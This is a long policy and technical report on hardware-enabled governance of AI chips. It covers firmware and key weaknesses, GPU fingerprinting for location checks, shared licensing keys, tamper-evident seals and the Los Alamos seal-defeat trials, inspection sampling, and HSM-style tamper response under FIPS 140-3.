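In an essay, Rohlf (2024) argued that a governance feature has to be extremely costly to defeat, and that the cost should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Firmware does poorly by this standard. Chips of the same model generally run the same code, so an attacker who can take control of one through a programming error can probably do the same to all of them. In terms of the earlier calculation, the attacker pays a fixed cost to find the flaw and almost nothing per device after that.

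Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for errors, and to target the source code and the engineers who write it. AI systems that find software flaws make this search easier for both attackers and defenders. Rohlf grants that the iPhone's security hardware has held up fairly well, but expects attackers to put far more resources into defeating a governance feature.

A manufacturer can release a fix for a firmware flaw, but the chip's owner has to install it, and the owner may be the attacker. Rollback protection only partly solves this problem. Suppose version 8 of the firmware has a flaw and version 9 repairs it. An owner who stopped updating at version 7 can still install version 8, because it has a valid signature and is newer than the chip's minimum. Raising that chip's minimum to version 9 would block version 8, but the owner can refuse the change.

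The regulator could withhold licences until the owner updates. This should work on an owner who has not yet exploited the flaw and needs the next licence. Withholding licences has no effect once the owner has used version 8 to disable the licence check.

Petrie wanted independent researchers to test each release before chips received it, since manufacturers may care more about low cost and avoiding disruption than about security. However, testing cannot prevent every universal attack. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can make malicious firmware look genuine, and so can an employee who slips a backdoor into an official release.

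### Attacks with the chip in hand

Secure boot can fail even when its code has no mistakes. A brief electrical disturbance during the signature check can make the processor miscalculate, and the device may then accept unsigned firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on firmware protected by secure boot. A common defence is to repeat important steps several times and compare the results. The manufacturer has to plan for this before the chip is made, because the first check is built into the silicon and no later update can strengthen it.

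A different kind of attack extracts the key that a chip uses to identify itself. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with the chip in a laboratory could do this using tools such as ion-beam machines and laser-scanning microscopes.

The two attacks threaten different features. Location checks and usage reports depend on the chip's private key, so an owner who steals the key can forge them. A licence check uses the regulator's public key, which isn't secret. Copying that key doesn't help the owner, who would have to replace it or make the chip skip the check.

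An owner could also try to interfere with the signals used by the meter that counts down the licence, so that the chip works without using up its allowance. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He thought physical attacks would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips, which is plausible but untested for this design.

### Identifying a GPU by its fingerprint

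Tee and Happel propose dealing with stolen keys by recognising the GPU from its physical characteristics. Manufacturing makes each GPU slightly different, and a suitable program can reveal the differences.

Their program makes the GPU's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from one GPU to another but stays fairly consistent on the same one, so it serves as a fingerprint. The server supplies a number, called a seed, that changes which parts of the GPU take part and how long they wait. Before the chip is sold, its fingerprints for many secret seeds are stored in a register. Later, the server sends one of these seeds, times the reply and compares it with the register. A recording of an earlier answer would not match the new seed.

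The researchers tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, running it ten times per GPU with each of two seeds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the register and used the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of checks, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

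These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was small. An error rate of 1.5%, which the interval allows, would mean 1,500 mistakes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and 100,000 GPUs are harder to tell apart than 24. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at larger scale. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after transport or restarts, or at different temperatures.

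Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the server has to subtract this from the reply time to work out the distance. If an owner made the program just 1% faster, they would gain 29 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre could travel about 2,900 kilometres and back in that time, which is further than from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. The owner could move the chip that far and still reply on schedule. Tee and Happel mention that owners might optimise the program or run the chip above its normal speed. A much shorter program would help, if it could still distinguish between GPUs.

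An attacker might also learn to predict a GPU's answers without having the GPU. Tee and Happel call for repeated adversarial testing and suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has beaten the known ones could still be caught by a new one. Even a perfect fingerprint would replace only the identity key and would not protect the licence check or the meter.

### Keys that cannot be changed

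The signature checks rely on public keys stored on the chip, and where the designer stores them determines whether the chip can recover from a leak. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence issuer's key is in memory that nobody can modify, so if the matching private key leaks, every chip will go on accepting forged licences. Petrie puts the regulator's key in the firmware instead, so a signed update can replace it after a leak, at least on chips whose owners install the update. However, his design relies more heavily on the manufacturer's own key, which is fixed in the silicon.

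The H100 supports key revocation, which lets a device stop accepting a compromised key. The device can then switch to another key only if the manufacturer provided one in advance. Revocation helps little if the signature method itself is broken and the spare keys use the same method. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could write firmware that a whole generation of chips would accept, without stealing anything or opening any device.

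A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break signature methods in common use today. RSA, for example, is secure only because factoring very large numbers is difficult, and such a computer could factor them quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

Petrie and Aarne would ideally have the processor in their flexHEG design use signatures that quantum computers could not forge. But researchers have studied most of these newer methods for less time than RSA, so relying on one of them alone would also be risky. A chip could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. The manufacturer would have to build this requirement into the first check before making the chip.

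### Who controls the off-switch

In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this and argued more broadly, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that any built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

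Critics of governance features often bring up the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location verification is different because it does not weaken encryption, and companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a reasonable answer for location checks, but an operating licence is a way to switch chips off. Letting a licence expire may be safer than having the chip obey a shutdown command, because there is no command for an intruder to send, but the buyer still depends on someone else to renew the licence.

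One response is to divide the power to give that permission. Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, or that a chip could accept signatures from only some of them, such as two out of three. A *k*-of-*n* rule names *n* signers and requires any *k* of them to approve. An attacker must then steal *k* keys to forge a licence, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers must refuse in order to block one.

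| Rule | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.7%. The real figure could be higher, since the same intelligence agency might go after all three. Requiring all three signatures makes forgery harder, but it gives each signer a veto, the power a foreign buyer is likely to fear most.

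Who holds the keys matters as much as how many holders must sign. Under a two-of-three rule, two close allies could shut down a third party's chips, so a buyer in China would hardly be reassured if the United States and one of its allies held two of the keys. No voting rule protects against a bug in the licensing code that lets an outsider stop the chips, and this risk was part of Nvidia's objection.

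Shared approval of licences is also incomplete protection if one company can rewrite the firmware that checks the licences. The manufacturer, or a government able to compel it, could release a version that ignores the other signers. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a flexHEG to accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it, with different parties approving different kinds of update. A firmware update cannot fully impose this rule on a chip whose first check accepts the manufacturer's signature alone. For those chips, the other parties would have to trust the manufacturer not to sign firmware without their approval, and a binding rule would require new chips.

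## Tamper evidence: seals, cameras and inspection

The next stage in the CNAS sequence lets the owner open the hardware but tries to make sure that somebody finds out. A seal cannot do this alone. Tamper evidence needs four things:

- a mark that changes when someone opens the device, and that is hard to restore
- a record of the mark's original state, kept where the owner cannot alter it
- an inspector who can reach the device and compare the mark with the record
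- a consequence that the owner wants to avoid.

Suppose a regulator's technician puts a numbered seal across the lid of a server tray and photographs it. The seal is useless if the owner can make an identical one, if the regulator loses the photograph and inspectors have nothing to compare the seal with, if inspectors cannot enter the building to look for damage, or if the fine is so small that the owner is willing to pay it.

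According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use, and even the H100 has no sealed log. Early versions would therefore have to rely mostly on external measures such as seals, cameras and enclosures.

### Seals and surface patterns

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, counts a seal as defeated only if an attacker opens it and then puts back the original or a copy so that it passes inspection.

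A random surface pattern is harder to copy than a printed serial number. For example, a technician could cover a screw with clear resin full of glitter and photograph the flakes. Anyone who removes the screw has to break the resin, and they cannot make the flakes in a new layer match the photograph. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could also mount components so that it is obvious if someone has taken them apart and reassembled them.

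Detecting tampering from a seal's pattern depends heavily on how well inspectors compare photographs of it. A tired inspector may miss a small difference, and heat or careless handling can change the pattern without any tampering.

### The Los Alamos trials

The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent many years trying to defeat seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 designs, and Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covered 94. By 2006 the team had studied 244 in detail. It found a way to defeat every design in all three sets.

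Johnston gives these figures for the fastest attack on each of the 244 seals:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for one well-practised person using low-tech methods. They exclude practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. Some seals took longer to defeat than these averages suggest. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported times from three seconds to two hours in an early trial.

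Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but an extra dollar per seal added only 0.3 seconds to the average defeat time.

The slides of *ShmooCon talk 2010* (2010) state that more than half of the 244 seal designs were in use for critical applications and 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported that at least 20 of the designs their team had defeated were then in nuclear use.

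The finding that every seal failed rests partly on the team's opinion. The team developed 393 attacks, and rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors confirmed only 7% of them. For another 34%, there was no user to test against, so the team relied on its own experience. In most of the remaining cases, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The trials are also about twenty years old. Even so, a buyer would be unwise to assume that a seal works because it is expensive or a nuclear agency uses it.

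Petrie and Aarne say that some seals have "reportedly been compromised", citing *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002). This understates the finding, as Johnston and his colleagues defeated every design they examined. Petrie and Aarne also argue that an owner would struggle to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. This may be true, but the seals would not be the main reason. At 1.4 minutes each, one person could defeat the seals on 100 devices in under two and a half hours. It would be harder to alter the accelerators themselves, avoid the cameras and keep the staff quiet.

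Better procedures would help. Johnston estimates that 60% of the attacks have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involve changing how people fit and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. He wants inspectors to know the likely attacks on their seals and to practise on attacked samples.

Treaties make these procedures harder to follow. Johnston and colleagues point out that the inspected state owns the site and the material, and that inspectors may only be allowed to watch while the state's own staff fit or remove the seals. Few seals, if any, were designed to work when the installer is dishonest. A treaty on AI chips could run into the same problem if a government refused to let foreigners handle its servers.

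### Evidence that disappears when someone opens the device

Johnston thinks conventional seals have a basic design flaw. Once opened, a seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the attacker time to hide that evidence or replace the seal with a counterfeit.

In his team's alternative, called anti-evidence, the seal holds secret information that shows nobody has opened it, and erases that information when someone does. An attacker has no damage to hide and does not know what information to put on a counterfeit.

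One of the team's prototypes, the Time Trap, used less than $8 worth of parts. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a secret code for that minute, and it erases all the codes for later times. An inspector who opens the container at 13:22 should see 13:22 and the matching code. An earlier time means somebody else opened it first. Headquarters can also use the code to confirm that the inspector made the check, since an inspector who stayed at home would not know it. Johnston says anti-evidence seals are much more secure than conventional ones, but he reports no attempts by outsiders to defeat them.

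An enclosure can apply the same principle to a whole accelerator by means of a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret from tiny manufacturing variations. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall:

1. When the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties and calculates a private key from them.
2. The device uses this key to sign a reply to a verifier, who recorded the matching public key when the enclosure was new.
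3. If someone cuts through the wall, the measurements change.
4. The next time the device starts, it calculates a different key, and the verifier rejects its signature.

This doesn't need a battery, because the wall's structure holds the evidence of tampering. It also lets the verifier check the enclosure remotely. But calculating the key can take seconds, so an attacker might act while an earlier copy is still in the device's memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the same circuit could keep monitoring the mesh after start-up and erase the key if it detects an intrusion, adding tamper response to tamper evidence.

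Remote checks should require a regular signal that all is well and treat its absence as a warning, because an owner can block an alarm. Johnston and colleagues proposed an "All OK" signal that only the inspectors know how to recognise, and Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for accelerators. If the signal stops, someone still has to visit the device, because the cause may be a fault. If one enclosure in a thousand failed its check by mistake each month, an owner of 10,000 would have about ten false alarms a month, and a real intrusion could go unnoticed among them.

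### Cameras and other sensors

With seals alone, inspectors don't learn of a break-in until their next visit. Cameras can shorten that delay. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes overlapping systems of ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. These could detect someone opening a rack without revealing what the chips inside were computing. Inspectors could also watch entrances and other points that people and equipment have to pass through, as they already do under arms control agreements.

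Petrie and Aarne note that data centres typically have cameras already. But the owner could switch them off or edit the recordings. For the footage to count as evidence, inspectors would need to trust the camera, its connection and the place where the recordings are stored. Johnston and colleagues consider a wide range of surveillance equipment highly vulnerable to deception by insiders and outsiders. Cameras and seals can protect each other to some extent, since an attacker would have to reach a sealed camera in view of another camera.

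Harack and colleagues argue that well-designed monitoring would not affect the owner's security at all. In a footnote, they are more cautious about military sites, where a precisely timestamped sound recording could help an enemy work out the location. The owner of an ordinary commercial data centre has less reason to object.

### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every accelerator. Suppose an owner has 10,000 and has altered 100 of them, and the inspectors choose 300 at random. Each altered device has a 97% chance of not being among the 300. The chance that all 100 escape is about

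0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05,

so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one.

This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. The Los Alamos trials suggest that even this figure is optimistic for conventional seals.

| Share of altered devices that inspectors recognise | Chance of finding at least one among 300 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
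|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | About 295 |
| Half | 78% | About 590 |
| One in ten | 26% | About 2,950 |

The last two rows assume that each miss happens by chance. An attack that fools the inspection every time would get past 10,000 inspections as easily as 300. Johnston's team called a seal defeated when an attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure. Larger samples help when inspectors are careless, but only a better mark or procedure helps against such an attack.

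The number of altered devices matters just as much. If the owner has altered only one, inspecting 300 gives at best a 3% chance of finding it. Four independent inspections a year would raise that to about 11%. Harack and colleagues likewise say that random inspection can work when a cheat requires changes to a large amount of hardware, but cannot guard against one that needs only a single modified device.

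Inspectors also have to spread their sample across many racks. Checking four complete racks of 72 accelerators would save time and cover 288 devices, nearly as many as before. But if the owner has put all 100 altered devices in two racks, inspectors have only about a 6% chance of choosing at least one of those two.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculates how many inspections it would take to catch a large training run. Under the proposed scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory, and the developer must keep training records that account for the fingerprints. An inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs that someone has interfered with the recording.

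Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and is barred from training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Doing that much computation in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 of the chips, or 3.8%. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have at least one from the run. Inspecting roughly 63 of the company's chips every 30 days, or 771 a year, would give a 90% chance of finding a chip with such a fingerprint. This guarantee covers only runs that continue to twice the limit, because fingerprints recorded before the limit are not evidence of a violation. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly change the company's chance of escaping detection, because the run would face more rounds of inspection.

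Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of this size. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The 1,000 figure is the least certain. It works out to about four chips per working day, which seems reasonable for reading a log and glancing at a seal. A search for well-hidden tampering could take much longer, and the number of inspectors would rise in proportion.

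Tamper evidence therefore suits rules that an owner can gain from breaking only by altering many devices and keeping them altered for a long time. Good examples are reports of how much computation a data centre has used and location checks on a large stock of chips. Tamper evidence is a poor way to protect a secret or to prevent something that takes only one altered device.

### Cases that strain the system

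An owner can hide altered devices by reporting them as lost, and this is much easier if the owner can report losses after the inspectors have named the 300 devices they will check. Only about three of the 100 altered devices will be on that list, so the owner has to explain three missing devices instead of a hundred. Inspectors can prevent this by finalizing the inventory before they draw the sample and treating any device the owner cannot produce as altered. They could also require owners to keep broken accelerators for collection. An honest owner will probably still lose a few devices, and a dishonest owner could use whatever allowance the rules make for such losses to hide altered ones.

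An owner could also disguise tampering as maintenance. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors return whenever an operator wants to replace failed hardware. These visits are manageable for a few buildings with large enclosures, but they would be a serious burden if every tray had its own seal. Petrie and Aarne want set maintenance procedures that let technicians reach the failed part without unsupervised access to the rest.

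Accidental damage to seals also makes sampling less likely to expose tampering. Suppose inspectors allow for one or two accidental breaks and act only if they find at least three broken seals. In the original example, with 100 altered devices and 300 inspections, the chance of reaching that threshold is about 58%, even if they recognise every altered device they inspect.

Announcing an inspection in advance gives the owner time to hide signs of tampering. With conventional seals, a day's notice may be enough, given how quickly the Los Alamos team could reseal what it had opened. Notice does less harm if the mark is hard to restore. Inspectors can also announce the visit but choose which devices to check only when they arrive, or demand a visit at short notice when they have a specific suspicion.

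Shavit suggests moving the chosen chips to a neutral site, which would suit owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Most servers are easy to remove, and the owner can take out the storage first. But the owner gets another chance to repair or swap a device during the journey, so the inspectors would need to take charge of it as soon as they choose it.

A thief needs to open only one device to copy a model's weights. Inspectors would probably not choose that device, and if they did, they would find the broken seal after the theft. The evidence could still help a company learn whether its model has leaked, but it wouldn't undo the leak. The theft of a chip's identity key is less serious if someone discovers it, because the key identifies only one device and the verifier can stop accepting it.

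Finally, the owner may refuse to let inspectors in. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. The comparison works well for a company whose licence or national law gives inspectors a right of entry, because the regulator can punish the refusal without proving what happened inside. It works less well for a state, which can claim, perhaps truthfully, that it is protecting military secrets. Offering a neutral site and equipment that both sides have checked would make that excuse less convincing. If the chips were smuggled, inspectors may not know who has them.

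### Is the nuclear standard good enough?

Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA model partly on the grounds that even states could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Protection against states therefore need not be perfect, as long as large-scale tampering leaves signs that others can find by inspecting devices, cutting open sample chips or checking chips against a register.

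Waiting for tamper-proof hardware could also mean missing the chance to require governance features at all. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, while secure metering and flexHEGs still need research. Drawing on CNAS's estimates, Ansari expects the latter two to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. A few countries control the manufacture of advanced chips and could require governance features in new designs, but Ansari expects that control to weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

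Seals and inspections are intrusive, but they also have a political advantage because they cannot be used to disable a data centre remotely. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that gives other governments that power. The IAEA, which works with the consent of member states, likewise cannot switch off a nuclear plant from a distance.

Ansari recognises several limits to the comparison. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

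The strongest reply is that a forbidden training run could finish before the next inspection. A state that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, and the uranium is a physical object that others may be able to find or seize, so its neighbours have some time to react. They would have no such time once a model is finished because, as Ansari acknowledges, people can copy its weights without physical limits.

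The reply is strongest when a single violation would be disastrous. When harm builds up over many violations, such as a company under-reporting its computing year after year, later evidence is still useful. Inspectors can also visit at intervals shorter than a forbidden run, or use cameras and enclosures that report problems within hours. These measures make Ansari's standard workable for many agreements, but they depend on tampering leaving marks that inspectors can read. The Los Alamos trials give reason for doubt, because several of the defeated seals came from the nuclear system that Ansari takes as a model.

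Inspectors cannot easily check for tampering by looking inside the chip. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, but Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine all the transistors of an advanced chip without destroying it, and examining one chip does not prove that the next is the same. Inspectors can therefore cut open a few samples, but for most devices they would have to look for signs of tampering on the packaging and enclosure.

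### Designing an enclosure for existing data centres

Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to AI accelerators with two to ten person-years of work. They want the design to fit hardware already in data centres, with usable results within one to three years of April 2025. By comparison, they allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing an open-source guarantee processor, the part of a flexHEG that monitors the accelerator.

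The team would first study how data centres handle security and repairs, then choose among seals, locks and cameras, and test the most promising combination under realistic conditions. Petrie and Aarne also want outside attackers to try to defeat it. The deadline is a reason to use proven technology and large enclosures, which need less redesign for each type of accelerator. The enclosure could even be the whole data centre.

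The estimate seems plausible for what Petrie and Aarne describe as a minimal level of tamper evidence. It covers design and testing, but not the cost of fitting the enclosures to a large fleet or paying inspectors for years. It also assumes that existing methods are good enough to adapt. If the best available seals are as weak as those in the Los Alamos trials, the team would have to advance the state of the art, which Petrie and Aarne say would take longer.

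A flexHEG prototype exists, but it measures an accelerator's power use and has no secure enclosure. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had built the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. Without such tests, the sampling figures depend on a guess about how often inspectors would recognise an altered accelerator.

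## How hardware security modules resist tampering

The last stage of the CNAS sequence would give AI chips the same level of protection as a hardware security module (HSM). Engineers have used HSMs for decades to protect cryptographic keys from attackers, so there are existing products to compare AI chips with.

Banks, for example, use HSMs to check the PINs that customers type at cash machines. The check uses a secret key, and if that key were in a server's ordinary memory, anyone who broke into the server could copy it. The bank therefore keeps the key in an HSM. The server sends the encrypted PIN to the HSM, which reports whether the PIN is correct without releasing the key. NIST's *Certificate #3164* describes one HSM, the IBM 4767, as a card that takes over a server's heavy cryptographic work and performs sensitive tasks inside a boundary that responds to tampering.

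This works only if an attacker cannot extract the key either by opening the case or by using commands the HSM accepts. The same would apply to an HSM holding an AI accelerator's key for signing usage reports.

### Detecting an intrusion

The main sensor is usually a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wire running through the walls of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to monitor it. A circuit inside the enclosure can measure the mesh's resistance, which rises sharply if a drill cuts a wire. The circuit can also measure capacitance (how much charge neighbouring wires hold at a given voltage), which changes if someone damages or moves the wires.

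The alarm needs some tolerance because heat and age also affect the readings. Suppose a mesh normally measures 1,000 ohms and the alarm goes off below 950 or above 1,050. A heatwave that raised the resistance by 6% would erase the keys without any tampering, while a small hole that raised it by 3% would go undetected. Tighter limits would catch the hole but cause more false alarms. A finer mesh helps with both problems because even a thin needle would damage several wires and produce a larger change.

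Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact or try to weaken the device first:

- **Temperature.** Some memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power if they are very cold, so an attacker might chill the device before breaking in. Petrie and Aarne suggest monitoring how fast the temperature changes as well as the temperature itself.
- **Voltage.** A brief disturbance can make a processor miscalculate, as in the attacks on secure boot.
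- **Light.** The inside of a closed enclosure is dark, so light suggests a hole. Lasers can also interfere with a working circuit.
- **Radiation.** X-rays and similar radiation can pass through a wall without cutting the mesh and may disturb the memory behind it.

A newer method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect. O'Gara and colleagues expect a breach to change the reflections, which would let one sensor protect the whole volume instead of just the walls. But researchers have so far used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite.

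Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors around and letting each one trigger the response independently, because an attacker could concentrate on disabling a single shared alarm circuit.

### Erasing the keys

The HSM has to erase its keys (zeroization) before the attacker can reach them. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensors at a few milliseconds.

An HSM can erase its secrets this quickly because it has little to wipe. It can encrypt most of its data under one master key and keep that key in memory that is easy to clear. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and without it the encrypted data is unreadable. For Level 4, the highest grade, NIST's 2009 draft required immediate erasure only of secrets stored unencrypted.

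When an HSM erases its keys in response to tampering, the rightful owner loses them too. A bank can prepare for this by keeping encrypted backups or a second HSM. The owner of an AI accelerator mainly wants its computing power, so tampering may need to trigger a harsher response that disables the chip itself.

The sensors also have to work while the HSM is switched off, or an attacker could unplug it before tampering with it, so most HSMs of this kind have a battery. Maringer and Hiller (2025) point out in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that the sensors must stay on for the device's whole life after it leaves a trusted factory, even if the device is in use for only a fraction of that time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power during shipping as well, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated in transit.

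If an HSM erases its keys when its battery runs low, as Entrust's card does, an attacker gains nothing by waiting for the battery to run down. But an honest owner who leaves the device in storage too long will also lose the keys.

### Deriving the key from the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure wall removes the need for a battery, because the device recalculates its key from the wall each time it starts and stores no key while the power is off.

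PUFs also make it harder for the manufacturer to keep a copy of the key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) explains that nobody can predict or control the variations a PUF measures, or build a second PUF that behaves the same way. Keys stored in fuses, by contrast, are vulnerable to an attacker who can image the chip.

Many chips already have a PUF based on variations between their memory cells, but O'Gara and colleagues caution that this type does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering. The PUF has to be part of the enclosure to do that.

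Maringer and Hiller analyse a design that wraps a foil around a whole circuit board. Two layers of electrodes in the foil form many tiny capacitors, and two more layers shield them from electrical interference. If an attacker drills a large enough hole, the readings from many capacitors change and the device can no longer reconstruct its key.

Ordinary changes in temperature and humidity also shift the readings, but the device must calculate exactly the same key every time. It therefore uses an error-correcting code, which can recover the key even if some readings are wrong. Maringer and Hiller give targets of less than one failure in a million attempts, or even one in a billion. For an owner of 100,000 devices that each start once a day, one in a million would mean a failure about every ten days, and one in a billion about every 27 years.

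Error correction can help the attacker too, because a code that repairs readings shifted by heat may also repair a few that a needle has destroyed. Maringer and Hiller therefore look for codes that correct the small errors of normal use but fail when a large share of the readings is missing. An attacker who has damaged part of the foil and read the rest should still need about 2<sup>128</sup> guesses, a common standard for encryption.

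They calculate that a practical design would need at least 459 cells to reach this standard if the device rounds each reading to one of eight values. Each rounded reading takes three bits to record, so the device would collect 1,377 bits of measurements to produce a key with 128 bits of security. They also show that 1,400 cells are enough if the attack destroys at least 18% of the readings, or at least 36% if the attacker can get the exact readings instead of the rounded ones. An attacker with a tool thin enough to destroy fewer readings would know more about the key than this guarantee allows.

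The rounding also involves a trade-off between making the key hard to guess and detecting tampering. If a designer chooses the eight ranges so that readings fall into each equally often, the key is harder to guess, but the ranges at the two extremes have to be wide, and tampering may not push a reading out of them. Ranges of equal width are equally sensitive to tampering, but some values become much more common than others, which makes the key easier to guess.

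The device also stores some correction data openly, and this data can reveal part of the key. Maringer and Hiller prove that one existing design must either leak information in this way or be insecure for some other reason.

### When the key is in use

A PUF gives the least protection while the device is running. The device is slow to calculate the key, and it then has to move the key along internal wires and hold it in registers, the processor's small working stores. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with laboratory equipment might read the key there.

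One defence is to arrange the enclosure so that reaching those wires destroys the PUF. Another is to use a "strong" PUF, which can produce many different keys, so the device doesn't have to expose the same one repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this doesn't help with stored data, because the device needs the same key each time to decrypt it.

Bellemare also cautions that researchers have used machine learning to attack strong PUFs, and that nobody has yet shown these PUFs to be secure. "Weak" PUFs, which are already common in commercial devices, produce only a few keys and so give a learning program little data to learn from.

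A PUF enclosure that switches to active monitoring after start-up depends on the same kinds of sensors as a battery-backed HSM, and has to respond just as quickly. Accelerators in a data centre run almost continuously, so the PUF would mainly benefit them in storage, in transit and during power cuts.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US and Canadian governments buy HSMs according to the FIPS 140 standard. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). An accredited laboratory tests the device for the vendor, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews the results and issues a certificate.

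The standard has had four levels since its first version in 1994. NIST explains that they were meant for data of different value, from routine office records to information that protects lives, and for different places, such as a guarded facility, an office or "a completely unprotected location". If an accelerator's owner wants to defeat its protection, the accelerator is in an unprotected location even in a guarded building, because the guards work for the owner.

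NIST leaves the detailed requirements to an international standard. The table sets out the main physical ones.

| Level | Protection against physical attack | Protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | None required |
| 3 | Numbered seals, barriers to probing through openings, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
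| 4 | Detection and erasure across the whole enclosure, and defences against deliberately induced faults | Built-in protection |

The four levels rise in the same order as the CNAS stages, but they are all in use at once, and each buyer chooses the one that suits its needs. CNAS instead wants the same kind of product to move up through the stages over time.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most when the owner is the attacker. At Level 3, the sensors may cover only the doors and removable covers, so someone who cuts through a solid wall might avoid them. At Level 4, the sensors must cover every side of the enclosure. According to a white paper from the chipmaker AMD, Level 4 devices also need built-in protection against abnormal conditions, whereas Level 3 devices can rely on tests showing that such conditions do not compromise them. The 2009 draft would have allowed Level 4 devices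 to rely on such tests too.

Some requirements concern attacks that never touch the components inside, such as inferring a key from the device's power use. NIST describes these requirements as the main change in FIPS 140-3. Others concern delivery. atsec (2019), a company that tests devices against the standard, lists delivery procedures and a check that operators hold authentication information from the vendor. Both measures could be useful for AI chips, which may pass through several resellers before they reach a data centre.

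NIST continues to revise how laboratories should apply the FIPS 140-3 standard. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing from 20 November 2026.

### Which devices have reached Level 4

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that had reached the top level, all sold by IBM and Private Machines.

This count is probably out of date, because many of the older certificates have since expired. NIST's *Certificate #4558* validated the IBM 4770 at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, with an end date of 21 September 2026. The certificate for the older IBM 4767, also Level 4, had already expired. NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list after the same date.

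According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, US federal agencies should not put devices with historical status in new systems, although they can still buy them for existing ones. Historical status does not mean that anyone has broken the device. NIST uses a separate label, "revoked", for certificates that are no longer valid.

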